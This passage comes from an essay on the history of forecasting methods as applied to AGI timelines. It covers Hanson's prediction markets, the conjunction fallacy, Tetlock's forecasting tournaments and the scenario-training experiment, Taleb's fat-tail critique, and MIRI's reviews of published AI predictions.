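The trader pays the difference, about 10.5. If the event happens, the shares pay 20, for a profit of 9.5. If it doesn't, the trader loses the 10.5. These amounts match a logarithmic score for improving on the previous forecast, because 100 times the natural logarithm of 0.55/0.50 is about 9.5.

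Like the Brier score, this rule gives people a reason to state what they believe. A trader who puts the chance at 70% and cares only about expected profit will keep buying until the price reaches 70%, because the next share would cost more than the trader thinks it is worth. Reaching that price takes about 85 shares and costs about 51.

The sponsor pays for this, but can't lose more than *b* ln 2 (about 69.3 in the example), however many people trade. A larger *b* makes the price harder to move. With *b* at 1,000, buying the same 20 shares would raise the price only to 50.5%, and the sponsor could lose up to 693.

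Hanson had good evidence that betting markets can forecast well. Markets inside Hewlett-Packard beat the company's official sales forecasts in 6 of 8 cases, and the Iowa Electronic Markets, which cover American presidential elections, were more accurate than major opinion polls in 451 of 591 comparisons. *Gambling Can Save Science* (2015) describes how a conversation about Hanson's 1990 paper later led economists to try a market on which psychology findings would fail to replicate. But all these markets were on questions that could be settled fairly soon and fairly clearly.

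### Why markets struggle with distant events

AGI may be decades away, and a bet on it ties up money until then. Suppose a coupon that pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2046 costs 50 cents today. A trader who is certain of winning but has to wait 20 years for the payment earns about 3.5% a year, less than a bond that pays 4%.

Hanson saw this problem in 1990 and proposed two solutions. The bank could invest the stakes, so that a winning coupon paid $1 plus the returns, and traders could sell their coupons early, as people do with forty-year bonds. Both would help, but a trader who puts the chance at 60% when the market price implies 50% would still expect to beat the ordinary return by less than 1% a year. Hanson conceded that traders might find better uses for their money, and that someone might hold the price at a false level, hoping that everyone else would give up first.

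A prediction market also needs someone to judge the outcome. For the Policy Analysis Market, the Economist Intelligence Unit was to judge how much instability had occurred in each country. It charged so much that the team had to cover only the Middle East instead of the whole world, as planned. AGI would be at least as hard to judge, since people who agree on every fact about an AI system can disagree about whether it counts as AGI.

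Prediction markets have the most difficulty with catastrophes. Hanson wrote that few people would bet on a nuclear war that destroys most of civilization, because they might not trust the bank to survive it. Suppose a trader believes there is a 50% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2050. A "yes" coupon is useless to her, because she would not be alive to spend the dollar. A "no" coupon pays in every future where she can spend money, so, ignoring interest, she would pay almost a dollar for it. If everyone reasoned this way, "yes" would sell for close to nothing even though everyone believed the chance of extinction was 50%. Very good outcomes cause a similar problem. Hanson wrote that few people would bet on technology soon making everyone too rich to care about money, even if they believed it would.

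Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold later used points or play money, which avoids tying up savings but can't reward anyone for having predicted extinction. Hanson himself proposed linking a distant question to nearer ones that research could settle. A market might price the chance of AGI by 2046 given that AI agents can finish multiweek software projects by 2028. The nearer event works much like a signpost in scenario planning, except that the market also puts a probability on what it implies.

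### Overcoming Bias and LessWrong

Hanson's habits of reasoning influenced AI safety more than his prediction markets did. In 2006 he and Yudkowsky became the main writers on Overcoming Bias, a group blog supported by the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford. The institute's publication list includes Hanson's *The policy analysis market* (2007), whose subtitle describes the project as "a thwarted experiment". Yudkowsky wrote hundreds of essays for the blog on how to reason well, and in 2009 these essays became the core of a new site, LessWrong. Their readers formed much of the early AI safety community, and some went on to work at MIRI.

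Readers learned to treat a willingness to bet as a test of sincerity. Hanson had written in *Extropy* that being challenged to bet makes people noticeably more careful about exactly what they claim. Someone who says that AI will "transform everything soon" has to choose a date and a measurable event before anyone can bet against them, which turns the claim into a forecast even if nobody bets.

It's hard to say how far the blogs caused the AI safety community's later preference for quantitative forecasting, because people who already liked numbers were more likely to read them. But the blogs gave their readers a shared argument against scenario planning.

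### The conjunction fallacy

Yudkowsky's argument starts from the rule that two events can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all. Tversky and Kahneman showed in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) that people often judge otherwise, an error they called the conjunction fallacy.

Tversky and Kahneman tested the rule on 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that Russia would both invade Poland and suspend relations with the United States that year. The forecasters also answered a question about oil, and 245 Canadian students answered similar problems. The table shows the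 geometric means of the estimates.

| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Who judged | Outcome alone | Outcome and cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of US–Soviet relations | Russian invasion of Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| 30% drop in US oil consumption | Dramatic rise in oil prices | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| North American flood that drowns over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

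In each case the added cause made the outcome seem more likely, although it could only make the whole description less likely. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people were judging how well the cause explained the effect, and that this raised their estimates.

The experiment is a problem for scenario planners, but its design weakens the case against them. Each forecaster saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves. The group that read about Poland may have learned of a route to a diplomatic break that the other group had overlooked. If so, 0.14% could be too low just as easily as 0.47% could be too high, and the story helped forecasters notice a possibility, which is what planners use stories for. Tversky and Kahneman also said that they had designed their problems to produce errors, so the results don't show how common such errors are.

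The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer disputes that these answers are errors. His paper *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991) argues that Tversky and Kahneman ignored the distinction between the probability of a single event and a relative frequency, such as how many men in a hundred have had a heart attack. Their own data partly support him. When they asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had heart attacks, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked for numbers out of 100 men instead, only 25% did. His objection doesn't help AI forecasters much, because if probability theory doesn't apply to a single event such as a diplomatic break, it doesn't apply to the arrival of AGI either.

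### Burdensome details and fictional evidence

In *Burdensome Details* (2007), Yudkowsky drew advice from the Istanbul experiment for anyone who reads about the future. The forecasters could not have compared the two versions, so he thought they needed a general habit of recoiling from the word "and", and should have cut their estimates for the combined event by a factor of at least four. His example of a suspect story was a nanotechnological war that begins when China refuses to abide by an arms control agreement. He wanted readers to ask how the writer knows it will be China, and to demand separate evidence for every other detail.

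If a story has ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With twenty steps it is about 12%. A reader who finds each step convincing may not notice that the whole story will probably not come true. The Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, has an entry on *Burdensome Details*, and critics later made the same criticism of AI 2027.

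Independence matters a lot here because the steps in a good story usually depend on each other. If the first step has a 90% chance and each of the other nine has a 99% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about an 82% chance.

Yudkowsky later warned against carelessly multiplying probabilities. *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* criticizes the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the 2016 Republican nomination. At 50% each, his chance of passing all six would be under 2%. After Trump had passed four, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 74%. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he first seemed, so his chances at the fifth should rise. The Alignment Forum's entry on the fallacy points out that anyone who tries hard enough can make almost any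 claim look unlikely by breaking it into stages. A skeptic could do this to Yudkowsky's own prediction that AI will cause a catastrophe.

Yudkowsky separately objected to using novels and films as evidence about the future. According to LessWrong's entry on *Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he coined that phrase in a 2003 talk. In an October 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he reports that when he brought up advanced AI, people mentioned the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots more than half the time. Science fiction writers choose events that make a good plot, so their stories are a badly biased sample of what could happen, even if the writers have already done some of the thinking. For example, a film is more likely to show a war between people and robots than a machine that wins at once, because the war can fill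 two hours.

This applies less directly to Kahn or Wack, who invented their stories to help people plan. But corporate planners also have to hold the attention of busy executives, which may lead them to favor dramatic stories with a clear chain of causes over messier ones that are just as likely.

### The planners' reply

A scenario planner can accept these calculations and still object that planners write stories to prepare people for a kind of future, without claiming that the details will come true. Any complete description of the next twenty years has a tiny probability, including the one that turns out to be correct. Tversky and Kahneman largely agreed, writing that scenarios can usefully stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but can be highly misleading as the main tool for judging probabilities.

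The reply works if the plan does not depend on the details. The labor ministry's story of rapid replacement might include the name of the company that builds the first capable agents and the month in which it releases them. Automatic unemployment insurance would work just as well with a different company and month, so those details do not weaken the plan. But if the ministry bought shares in the named company to pay for benefits, Yudkowsky's argument would fully apply. A team can check whether its plan depends on the details by removing them one at a time and seeing whether its advice changes.

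The reply is less convincing about how readers judge scenarios. The Istanbul forecasters were professionals, and a single added clause more than tripled their average estimate. An executive who is given no probabilities can still form one, and will probably base it on how vivid the story is. A rough probability beside each scenario might prevent this better than a warning that the scenarios are not predictions.

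Planners have a better argument, and one version of it comes from inside effective altruism. *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* describes a person who sits down at a poker table without knowing the rules or what a deck of cards is. It would be more sensible for that person to ask what everyone is doing than to start calculating odds. The essay makes the same point about AGI. A probability is only as good as the list of possibilities behind it, so the writer wants "a default story of the future" and reasons to expect it before looking at numbers. The essay also argues that effective altruists mistake disagreements about how the world works for disagreements about probabilities. It explains why a forecaster needs something like a story first, but it doesn't show that stories produce better lists of possibilities than other methods do.

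### Hanson and Yudkowsky as storytellers

Hanson and Yudkowsky often relied on detailed stories themselves. Hanson's 1990 paper has a section headed "Scenarios", and his *Extropy* article explains betting markets through the story of Pat, an invented, scruffy physics student whose professor dismisses his theory. Over about fifteen years, the market's estimate that Pat is right falls from 30% to 1% and then climbs to 98%, and he makes $700,000 on an investment of $20,000. Hanson meant the story as an illustration rather than a forecast, and it shows more clearly than the formulas how a market might treat an outsider.

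In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about AI at length on Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky described a single project whose AI improves itself so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world, perhaps within weeks. Hanson expected computer emulations of human brains to come first, and many competing organizations to share in the growth that followed. Each supported his account with mechanisms and historical analogies, such as the evolution of the human brain and the Industrial Revolution. Hanson later wrote a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), about the working lives, cities and love affairs of emulated people.

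By the standard of *Burdensome Details*, both accounts needed evidence for many separate claims. Hanson's is easier to defend, because much of his book works out what standard economics and social science would imply if cheap emulations existed. For instance, if emulations became cheap to copy, competition would push their wages down toward the cost of running them. Such details can be quite likely given the starting assumption, even if the assumption itself is not.

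## Philip Tetlock's experiments with forecasters and scenarios

Hanson and Yudkowsky each told a detailed story about AI, and nobody had a way to score either story. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found ways to score experts' political forecasts. His results probably influenced the AI safety community's views on method more than any other results did, and they include two direct tests of scenarios.

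### Foxes and hedgehogs

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock evaluated almost 20 years of predictions by people who studied politics and economics for a living. He analyzed 82,361 predictions by 284 experts, according to a library's review of his later book *Superforecasting* (ICPL). Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that a typical question offered three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The experts rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. Tetlock then graded the experts on calibration and on discrimination, meaning how sharply their probabilities separated what happened from what didn't.

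The experts barely did better than someone who gives every outcome a one-in-three chance. People often retell this as experts doing no better than a dart-throwing chimp. Tetlock never used any chimps, as *Book Review* (2016) notes on Slate Star Codex, a blog popular with rationalists. Experts did no better with more experience or in their own field. Simple rules that extended the recent past beat them, and statistical models beat them easily. Collins also reports the economist Bryan Caplan's complaint that Tetlock was too hard on the experts. Caplan argued that because the questions were difficult and offered only sensible answers, experts got no credit for knowing that an economy won't grow by a million percent.

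The experts' style of thinking did affect their accuracy. Tetlock called some of them hedgehogs, who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, and others foxes, who know many small things and distrust grand theories. Foxes did better on both calibration and discrimination. They also revised their views more when events proved them wrong. Foxes made 59% of the revision required by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, while hedgehogs made 19%.

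### The scenario exercise

Scenario consultants offer to reduce overconfidence by getting clients to imagine a wider range of futures. If that works, it should make hedgehogs think more like foxes and forecast better. Tetlock tested this on some of his experts, using questions about the Japanese economy and whether Canada would break up.

The experts' initial probabilities for Canada added up to about 100%, as they should. They then worked through a tree of more specific possibilities, in which a separatist party won or lost elections, a referendum passed or failed, and the economy did well or badly. When they gave each branch its own probability, the total averaged 158% overall and 209% among the foxes. In a post for Econlib (2006), Caplan adds that the exercise most affected foxes who specialized in the topic. Hedgehogs were less affected because they scoffed at the odder possibilities.

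Exercises like this usually end with the participants scaling their probabilities to total 100%, but that doesn't remove the distortion. Suppose an expert starts with a 20% chance of a breakup and an 80% chance that Canada survives. She then imagines three routes to a breakup and gives each 25%, but leaves survival at 80%, so her total is 155%. Scaling everything down in proportion makes the chance of a breakup 48%, more than twice her original figure. These numbers are invented, but Tetlock's foxes had a similar problem. After the adjustment, their forecasts were no more accurate than the hedgehogs'.

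The result fits with the Istanbul experiment, in which an added cause made a diplomatic break seem more likely. The evidence that scenarios inflated the totals is stronger than the evidence that they reduced accuracy, because probabilities that add up to 158% are wrong whatever happens. LeCompte describes the evidence on accuracy as limited in *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review. Canada stayed together, so any exercise that made people take a breakup more seriously was bound to hurt their scores. The same exercise might have helped oil analysts in 1972.

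Most scenario planners leave out probabilities, which can hide this error instead of preventing it. In *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Kokotajlo (2019) describes answering a series of questions about different causes of human extinction and realizing that his answers were going to add up to more than 100%. He thought he would have missed the mistake if he hadn't been writing down numbers.

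LeCompte reports one benefit of the exercises. Experts who went back over the possibilities that had once been open remembered their old forecasts more accurately and were less inclined to think they had known the outcome all along.

### The intelligence tournament

In 2011 IARPA, which also paid for DAGGRE, began a four-year forecasting tournament. Its program, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)*, aimed to "dramatically enhance the accuracy, precision, and timeliness of intelligence forecasts". Five university-based teams submitted probabilities every day. IARPA wanted them to beat a control group's combined forecast by 20% in the first year and by 50% in the fourth.

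The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, beat the control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. It beat other university teams by 30% to 70%. Kokotajlo takes these figures to mean the project's Brier scores were lower by those percentages. According to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, IARPA stopped funding the other teams after the second year. The project also did better than a prediction market that included intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

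One question asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would lose or leave office as Italy's prime minister before January 1, 2012. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that questions in the first two years stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most. IARPA scored the answers on Brier's original scale from 0 to 2. Kokotajlo calculates that forecasters who say 80% and are right 80% of the time would score 0.32, about the middle of the field, while those who say 93% and are right 93% of the time would score about 0.13, close to the best.

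The project recruited thousands of volunteers and combined their forecasts, giving more weight to people with good records. It then "extremized" the result by pushing it toward 0% or 100%. In *Better forecasting*, Collins gives the example of moving a 70% forecast to 85%. The reasoning is that each volunteer has only part of the available information and would be more confident with all of it. This is risky because moving 70% to 85% improves the expected Brier score only if such events happen more than 77.5% of the time. An expert told Kokotajlo that the method's success in the tournament now looks like a fluke.

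At the end of the first year, the project took the top 2% of its forecasters, named them superforecasters and put them in five teams of twelve. In the second year, their forecasts from the first week of a question scored 0.25 on average, against about 0.39 for ordinary teams. In the last week they scored 0.07, against 0.16. Luck can't explain most of this, because roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. They also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question while members of ordinary teams made 1.6. The project didn't randomly assign any superforecasters to ordinary teams, so it's hard to tell how much of their lead came from talent and how much from working with each other.

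### Probability training against scenario training

The project also ran an experiment within the tournament, which is the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two traditions. In the first year, Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to receive probability training, scenario training or no training. Each training module took about 45 minutes. They also randomly assigned the volunteers to work alone, to work alone but see other people's forecasts, or to work in teams.

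In the probability module, volunteers learned to start with how often an event had occurred in a reference class (a set of similar past cases), to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence. In the scenario module, they learned to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. The scenario module also included warnings against predicting too much change and against giving alternatives probabilities that add up to more than 100%, the error Tetlock had seen in the Canadian exercise.

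The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better, for questions that stayed open at least a month. Each score is a simple average over the three ways of working.

| When people made the forecast | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Middle two weeks | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Last week | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Both kinds of training improved accuracy over the year. Probability training did better than scenario training, but the gap was small, roughly a seventh of a standard deviation (*p* = 0.026, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 2.6% of the time if the two were equally good). The benefit of scenario training seems to come mostly in the first week, though Mellers and colleagues don't report a test of that pattern. The pattern would make sense if imagining possibilities is most useful before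 much news has arrived.

A second analysis of the same year, *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016), found no difference between the two kinds of training. The improvement over no training was 10% for probability training and 11% for scenario training. The analysis counted only people who had answered more than 30 questions, which left 119 in one group and 113 in the other. A comparison of groups that small could easily miss a gap of a seventh of a standard deviation, so the two papers don't really conflict. Probability training was probably a little better, but the evidence is weak.

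The project never repeated the comparison. Mellers and colleagues write that in the second year they reassigned the people with scenario training to probability training or to no training, while Chang and colleagues write that the project merged the two modules. In both accounts, no later group received scenario training alone.

Chang and colleagues say the scenario module closely resembled the training that intelligence analysts already received. It was very different from scenario planning at Shell. The volunteers spent 45 minutes on the module, whereas Wack's team spent years studying the oil business. The volunteers also had no strategy to test, and they used scenarios to arrive at a probability, which Kahn would have considered beside the point.

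The experiment also measured only accuracy, on questions that IARPA had already written. A scenario team may be most useful when it notices a question that nobody has asked, or finds that a plan works in only one future. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign organizations to use scenarios or forecasts and then compare how well their plans worked. The result still offers planners some encouragement. The Canadian exercise had suggested that scenarios make forecasts worse, but a short course in scenario thinking, with warnings about the known errors, improved forecasts.

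### Taleb's objection

In September 2011 IARPA asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by the end of the year. That December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored an average of 1.44 on the question, about the same as a constant forecast of 15% would have. Untrained people working alone did slightly better, at 1.31.

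The score would have been the same if the confrontation had started a war. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who wrote *The Black Swan*, thinks this makes such scores nearly worthless for managing risk. He and Tetlock first set out the problem in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013). The paper separates "binaries", which have a yes-or-no result, from "vanilla" exposures, which include most real risks and where the size of the gain or loss varies.

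Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, illustrates this with a trader who expects the market to rise but bets that it will fall. If there is a 70% chance of a 1% rise and a 30% chance of a 10% drop, the market will probably go up, but its expected change is a loss of 2.3%, so the trader is right to bet against it.

The same reasoning applies to disasters. Let *X* be the number of deaths, *K* a threshold and *P* the probability that *X* exceeds *K*. The expected number of deaths from events above the threshold is

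*K* × *P* + ∫ Pr(*X* > *x*) d*x*, with the integral running from *K* to infinity.

The first term would be the total if every such disaster killed exactly *K* people, and the second accounts for disasters that kill more. In a fat-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding *x* shrinks only in proportion to *x*^−α, and extreme events are more common when α is smaller. For α above 1, the total is *K* × *P* × α/(α − 1).

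Suppose there is a 1% chance of a pandemic that kills more than a million people, and death tolls above a million follow a power law with tail exponent α. Multiplying 1% by a million gives 10,000 expected deaths, but the correct figure is 15,000 if α is 3 and 110,000 if α is 1.1. If α is 1 or less, it is infinite. Two forecasters who both say 1% will get the same Brier score even if one believes α is 3 and the other 1.1.

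Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo applied this to COVID-19 in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020). They estimated that α for pandemic deaths was below 1, and dismissed the use of tournaments to assess extreme events as the "superforecasting" masquerade. They wanted governments to study how extreme such events can get and to act early. The Dutch, for example, build their dikes for the highest seas they can expect, not for the average sea level.

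The Brier score also handles rare events poorly. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), a paper about AI systems as forecasters, argues that the usual measures don't sufficiently penalize people who ignore extreme risks. On the modern Brier scale, forecasters who say 0% when the true chance is 1% worsen their expected score by only 0.0001, while those who say 50% when the true chance is 60% worsen theirs by 0.01, a hundred times as much. Someone could therefore become a superforecaster while giving every unlikely catastrophe a 0% chance.

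### Tetlock's reply

In *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), Tetlock, Lu and Mellers answer that they never set out to measure extreme risks. IARPA had chosen questions about events that its question writers considered 10% to 90% likely, so that differences in forecasting skill would show. Tetlock and his coauthors compare Taleb's complaint to dismissing a 30% improvement in eyesight because people still can't see predators miles away. They add that better forecasts of small events, such as minor naval clashes, could provide early warning of large ones.

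They also argue that more accurate forecasts would let governments guard against threats with fewer false alarms. Suppose a government wants an alarm that catches 84% of real threats. They roughly estimate that it would have to accept false alarms in 67% of harmless cases with ordinary forecasters, but in only 50% with superforecasters. How many false alarms to tolerate is a value judgment, which they leave to policymakers.

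Their best argument is that nobody can take precautions against everything. Anyone can invent a worst-case story about genetically modified crops or a particle accelerator, and a government that decides which of these dangers to spend money on is judging how likely they are, whether or not it states a number.

Tetlock and colleagues concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect their methods to help less as events become rarer, until they hardly help at all. They also acknowledge that nobody had tested whether superforecasters could handle extreme risks, and mention a planned series of studies on risks to human existence.

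In *The Probability Conflation* (2023), Taleb, Richman and colleagues deny that the two approaches complement each other, and say the 2013 paper claimed the exact opposite. They ask whether raising the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make any practical difference. They also ask why such remarkably skilled forecasters need public and charitable money instead of getting rich.

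Taleb has the stronger mathematical argument. A good record on yes-or-no questions does not show that a forecaster can judge how bad a disaster would be, and according to the abstract of the 2013 paper, using binary bets to protect against open-ended losses "can be disastrous". But the answer to Taleb's question about 15% and 17% depends on the probability at which the decision changes. In the labor ministry's choice between an emergency fund and automatic insurance, that threshold was about 54%, so a move from 53% to 55% would change the choice, but a move from 15% to 17% would not.

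Taleb's own methods offer little help with AGI. Statisticians can estimate α for wars and pandemics because many have occurred, but there have been no AGI disasters. His more general advice, to reduce exposure without waiting for good estimates, is close to what scenario planners already do.

### From one-year questions to AGI

Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027, studied the tournament in 2019 to learn how AI Impacts should make its forecasts. He accepted that the tournament provides no direct evidence about whether anyone can predict advanced AI, but he thought the winners' habits looked like general skills for finding the truth, and he wanted to imitate them. The data give this view some support, since people who forecast well on one region or type of question tended to do well on others.

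The time horizon is a bigger problem. In Tetlock's earlier study, accuracy declined toward chance on questions five years out, and he has written that there is no evidence that anyone can predict politics or economics ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". Superforecasters were more accurate at 300 days than ordinary forecasters were at 100, but we can't infer much about forecasts for 2045 from an advantage of several months.

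Some subjects are also easier to predict far ahead than others. Kokotajlo points out that weather information is useful for days and climate information for decades. A superforecaster he interviewed guessed that the falling price of computing hardware would be fairly easy to forecast and the appearance of new technologies very difficult. Albright's panel had also found that Kahn's predictions were most accurate in computing. AGI forecasters often have to predict both how much computing power will be available and what people will build with it.

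Using comparison classes is the technique with the best evidence behind it, but it may also be the hardest to apply. In the tournament's fourth year, forecasters could tick a box to show which principles they had used. Forecasts that relied on comparison classes were more accurate, while those that relied on "wildcards, accidents, and black swans" were not clearly better or worse. Kokotajlo suspected that questions with a good comparison class might be easier to forecast. People disagree about which class fits AGI. Some compare it to earlier inventions and others to the Industrial Revolution, so they get different base rates. Yudkowsky calls this kind of dispute "reference class tennis".

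AGI forecasters can more easily borrow other habits, such as averaging independent estimates and revising their own often, though without outcomes they can't find out whether this is working. Tetlock suggests replacing one distant question with a cluster of precise, nearer ones that bear on it, an idea he later combined with scenario planning. A question about next year's computing prices is quite similar to the ones IARPA asked, so the tournament is good evidence about who would answer it well. But getting from those answers to a date for AGI requires explaining how AI will develop, and IARPA never tested whether superforecasters are better at that than other people.

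## The 2013–2014 forecasting review at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

By 2012, people had been publishing dates for human-level AI for about sixty years. Two researchers at MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, collected 257 predictions about AI from the literature, including 95 that indicated when human-level AI would arrive. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analyzed those 95 to find out how reliable they were.

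Stuart Armstrong, of the Future of Humanity Institute, first reduced each prediction to a single year. He used the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, and the named year if the predictor gave it a 50% chance. Some people had predicted only superintelligence, or AI slightly below human level. He didn't adjust those dates, because the two kinds of prediction were about equally common.

The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. The predictions also clustered 16 to 25 years ahead, the range given by 21 of the 62 (34%) that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts and 13 of the 33 (39%) that they attributed to non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also found that the predictions did not fit a popular joke that AI experts expect AI just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions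 fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala expected experts to do badly because people develop good judgment on repetitive tasks with quick feedback, and someone who predicts the arrival of AI gets almost no feedback. They also thought that forecasters can estimate how long a job will take if it needs only money and hard work, but not if it needs a new idea. They asked, for example, how anyone would estimate when somebody would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859. Many people who predicted AI from the growth of computing power had assumed that no new ideas were necessary.

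### An error in the spreadsheet

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known result, that experts and non-experts predicted much the same dates for strong AI, came from a misread spreadsheet. In *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the research group AI Impacts points out that the published data don't divide people into experts and non-experts. The column that Armstrong and Sotala used recorded how each person had reached the prediction, with "expert authority" as one possible entry. An AI researcher who relied on a model therefore counted as a non-expert. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that they made the mistake.

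Armstrong then compared the predictions again, using four groups that AI Impacts had drawn up. "AGI" here means researchers who worked specifically on human-level AI.

| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All predictions | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ a good deal, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". AGI researchers may have been the most optimistic because they knew the most, or because optimists are more likely to choose that career.

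The clustering held up better after the correction. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, people writing before and after 2000 expected AI after a similar number of years, so the predicted dates tended to move later. This is a reason to distrust the dates, but it doesn't prove bias. A person who thinks AI is two centuries away has little reason to publish a prediction, so a collection of published dates will contain too many near ones.

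### Muehlhauser's bounds

Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, began *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013) with a 2009 conversation in which Yudkowsky said it seemed obvious that people would build a self-improving AI within one to ten decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson agreed that such a machine was possible but thought a few thousand years was a more reasonable estimate.

Muehlhauser considered it unreasonable to be 70% confident either that AI was less than 30 years away or that it was more than 100 years away. Anyone confident of either, he wrote, "is pretending to know too much". His view implies that the probability of AI should be below 70% by 2043 and above 30% by 2113.

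He thought this narrowed his own probability distribution quite a lot, but the bounds are still so wide that stating them is close to admitting deep uncertainty. Someone who gives a 65% chance of AI by 2043 satisfies both conditions, and so does someone who gives a 65% chance that it will come after 2113. The first person should want safety research finished within a few decades, while the second could reasonably leave much of it to people not yet born.

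Muehlhauser nevertheless gave forecasters mostly quantitative advice. He recommended that they state explicit probabilities so that they could learn from their mistakes, and that they compare their estimates with group averages and prediction markets. He also recommended scenarios, provided they came with "clear diagnostic signposts" that policymakers could watch for. As MIRI's director, he had thus endorsed a form of scenario planning a year before anyone working for the institute argued that it should come first.

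### What Naik found out about scenarios

That argument came from Vipul Naik, who did contract work under Muehlhauser from January to August 2014, according to his page *Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)*. Most of the work was a review of forecasting, which he published on LessWrong as a series of posts on subjects such as climate science, rare events and technological progress. The posts gave his own views, and *Some historical evaluations of forecasting* opens with a notice that MIRI had not formally vetted it.

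In *Scenario planning*, Naik reviewed the method before recommending it for AI. He had read two books by Peter Schwartz, a co-founder of the scenario consultancy Global Business Network, and skimmed a textbook. He took a second success story about Shell from Schwartz. In the 1980s, Shell's planners looked for ways the oil price might fall. They identified the collapse of the Soviet Union as one, because it would end European limits on Russian imports. Shell didn't think this was very likely, but it invested in fewer wells and spent more on reducing extraction costs. Like the 1973 story, this one comes from someone with a professional interest in scenarios.

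Naik found very limited research on whether scenario planning works, though the findings tended to be positive. Companies that adopted the method early might already have been better at planning. He tentatively concluded that it was useful, but saw no rigorous way to show it.

Naik also noticed that scenario planners make forecasts even when they don't mean to. When they name an early indicator for a scenario, they are predicting that the rest of the scenario will probably follow if the indicator appears. Their scenarios usually share an opening stretch before they diverge, and that stretch is a forecast too. Some guides say that the scenarios should be about equally likely, so that 25%, 35% and 40% would be acceptable but 1%, 10% and 89% would not. Naik wasn't sure how strict this rule was. It would be a bad rule for AI safety, because a team that followed it would leave out a human extinction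 scenario with a 1% chance of happening.

### The case for scenarios

On July 25, 2014, Naik argued in a post to people in AI safety that most of the effort in thinking about AI progress should go into scenarios, and less into quantitative forecasts.

Naik started from how uncertain it was when AI would arrive. People who expected it within a few decades usually cited Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. That trend had lasted about 50 years but seemed to be ending, and a forecaster also had to guess how fast software would improve. Naik conceded that extending a trend is arguably still the best way to forecast, but he thought considering several futures would prepare people better for what actually happened.

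He then answered the charge of unfalsifiability, which he suspected had helped draw rationalists to numbers. He argued that numbers aren't inherently rigorous. If a researcher surveys experts by phone or online, people who have never thought the question through will supply dates, and the results will look precise without being accurate. Asking the same experts for detailed scenarios would make them think about how the issues fit together, though he admitted that they might also get lost in a make-believe world. He still thought numerical forecasts were worth recording, especially for the near future, where forecasters could learn from the results.

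Scenarios have a feedback problem too, since nobody can wait a century to see which one comes true. Naik proposed breaking the century into steps of 10 to 15 years. A team would write scenarios for the first step, then a new set following from each of those. Three scenarios per 15-year step would produce 9 after 30 years and 27 after 45, whereas Wack had thought that even six were far too many for Shell's managers.

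Naik's solution was that some paths would merge, because slow progress followed by fast can lead to the same place as fast followed by slow. Suppose the three scenarios at each step are slow, medium and fast, worth 0, 1 and 2 units of progress. After three steps the total is between 0 and 6, so the 27 paths have only 7 endpoints. But merging them loses information that planners need. If the fast period comes first, governments and safety researchers have much less time to prepare for the most powerful systems, even though the world in 2060 looks the same.

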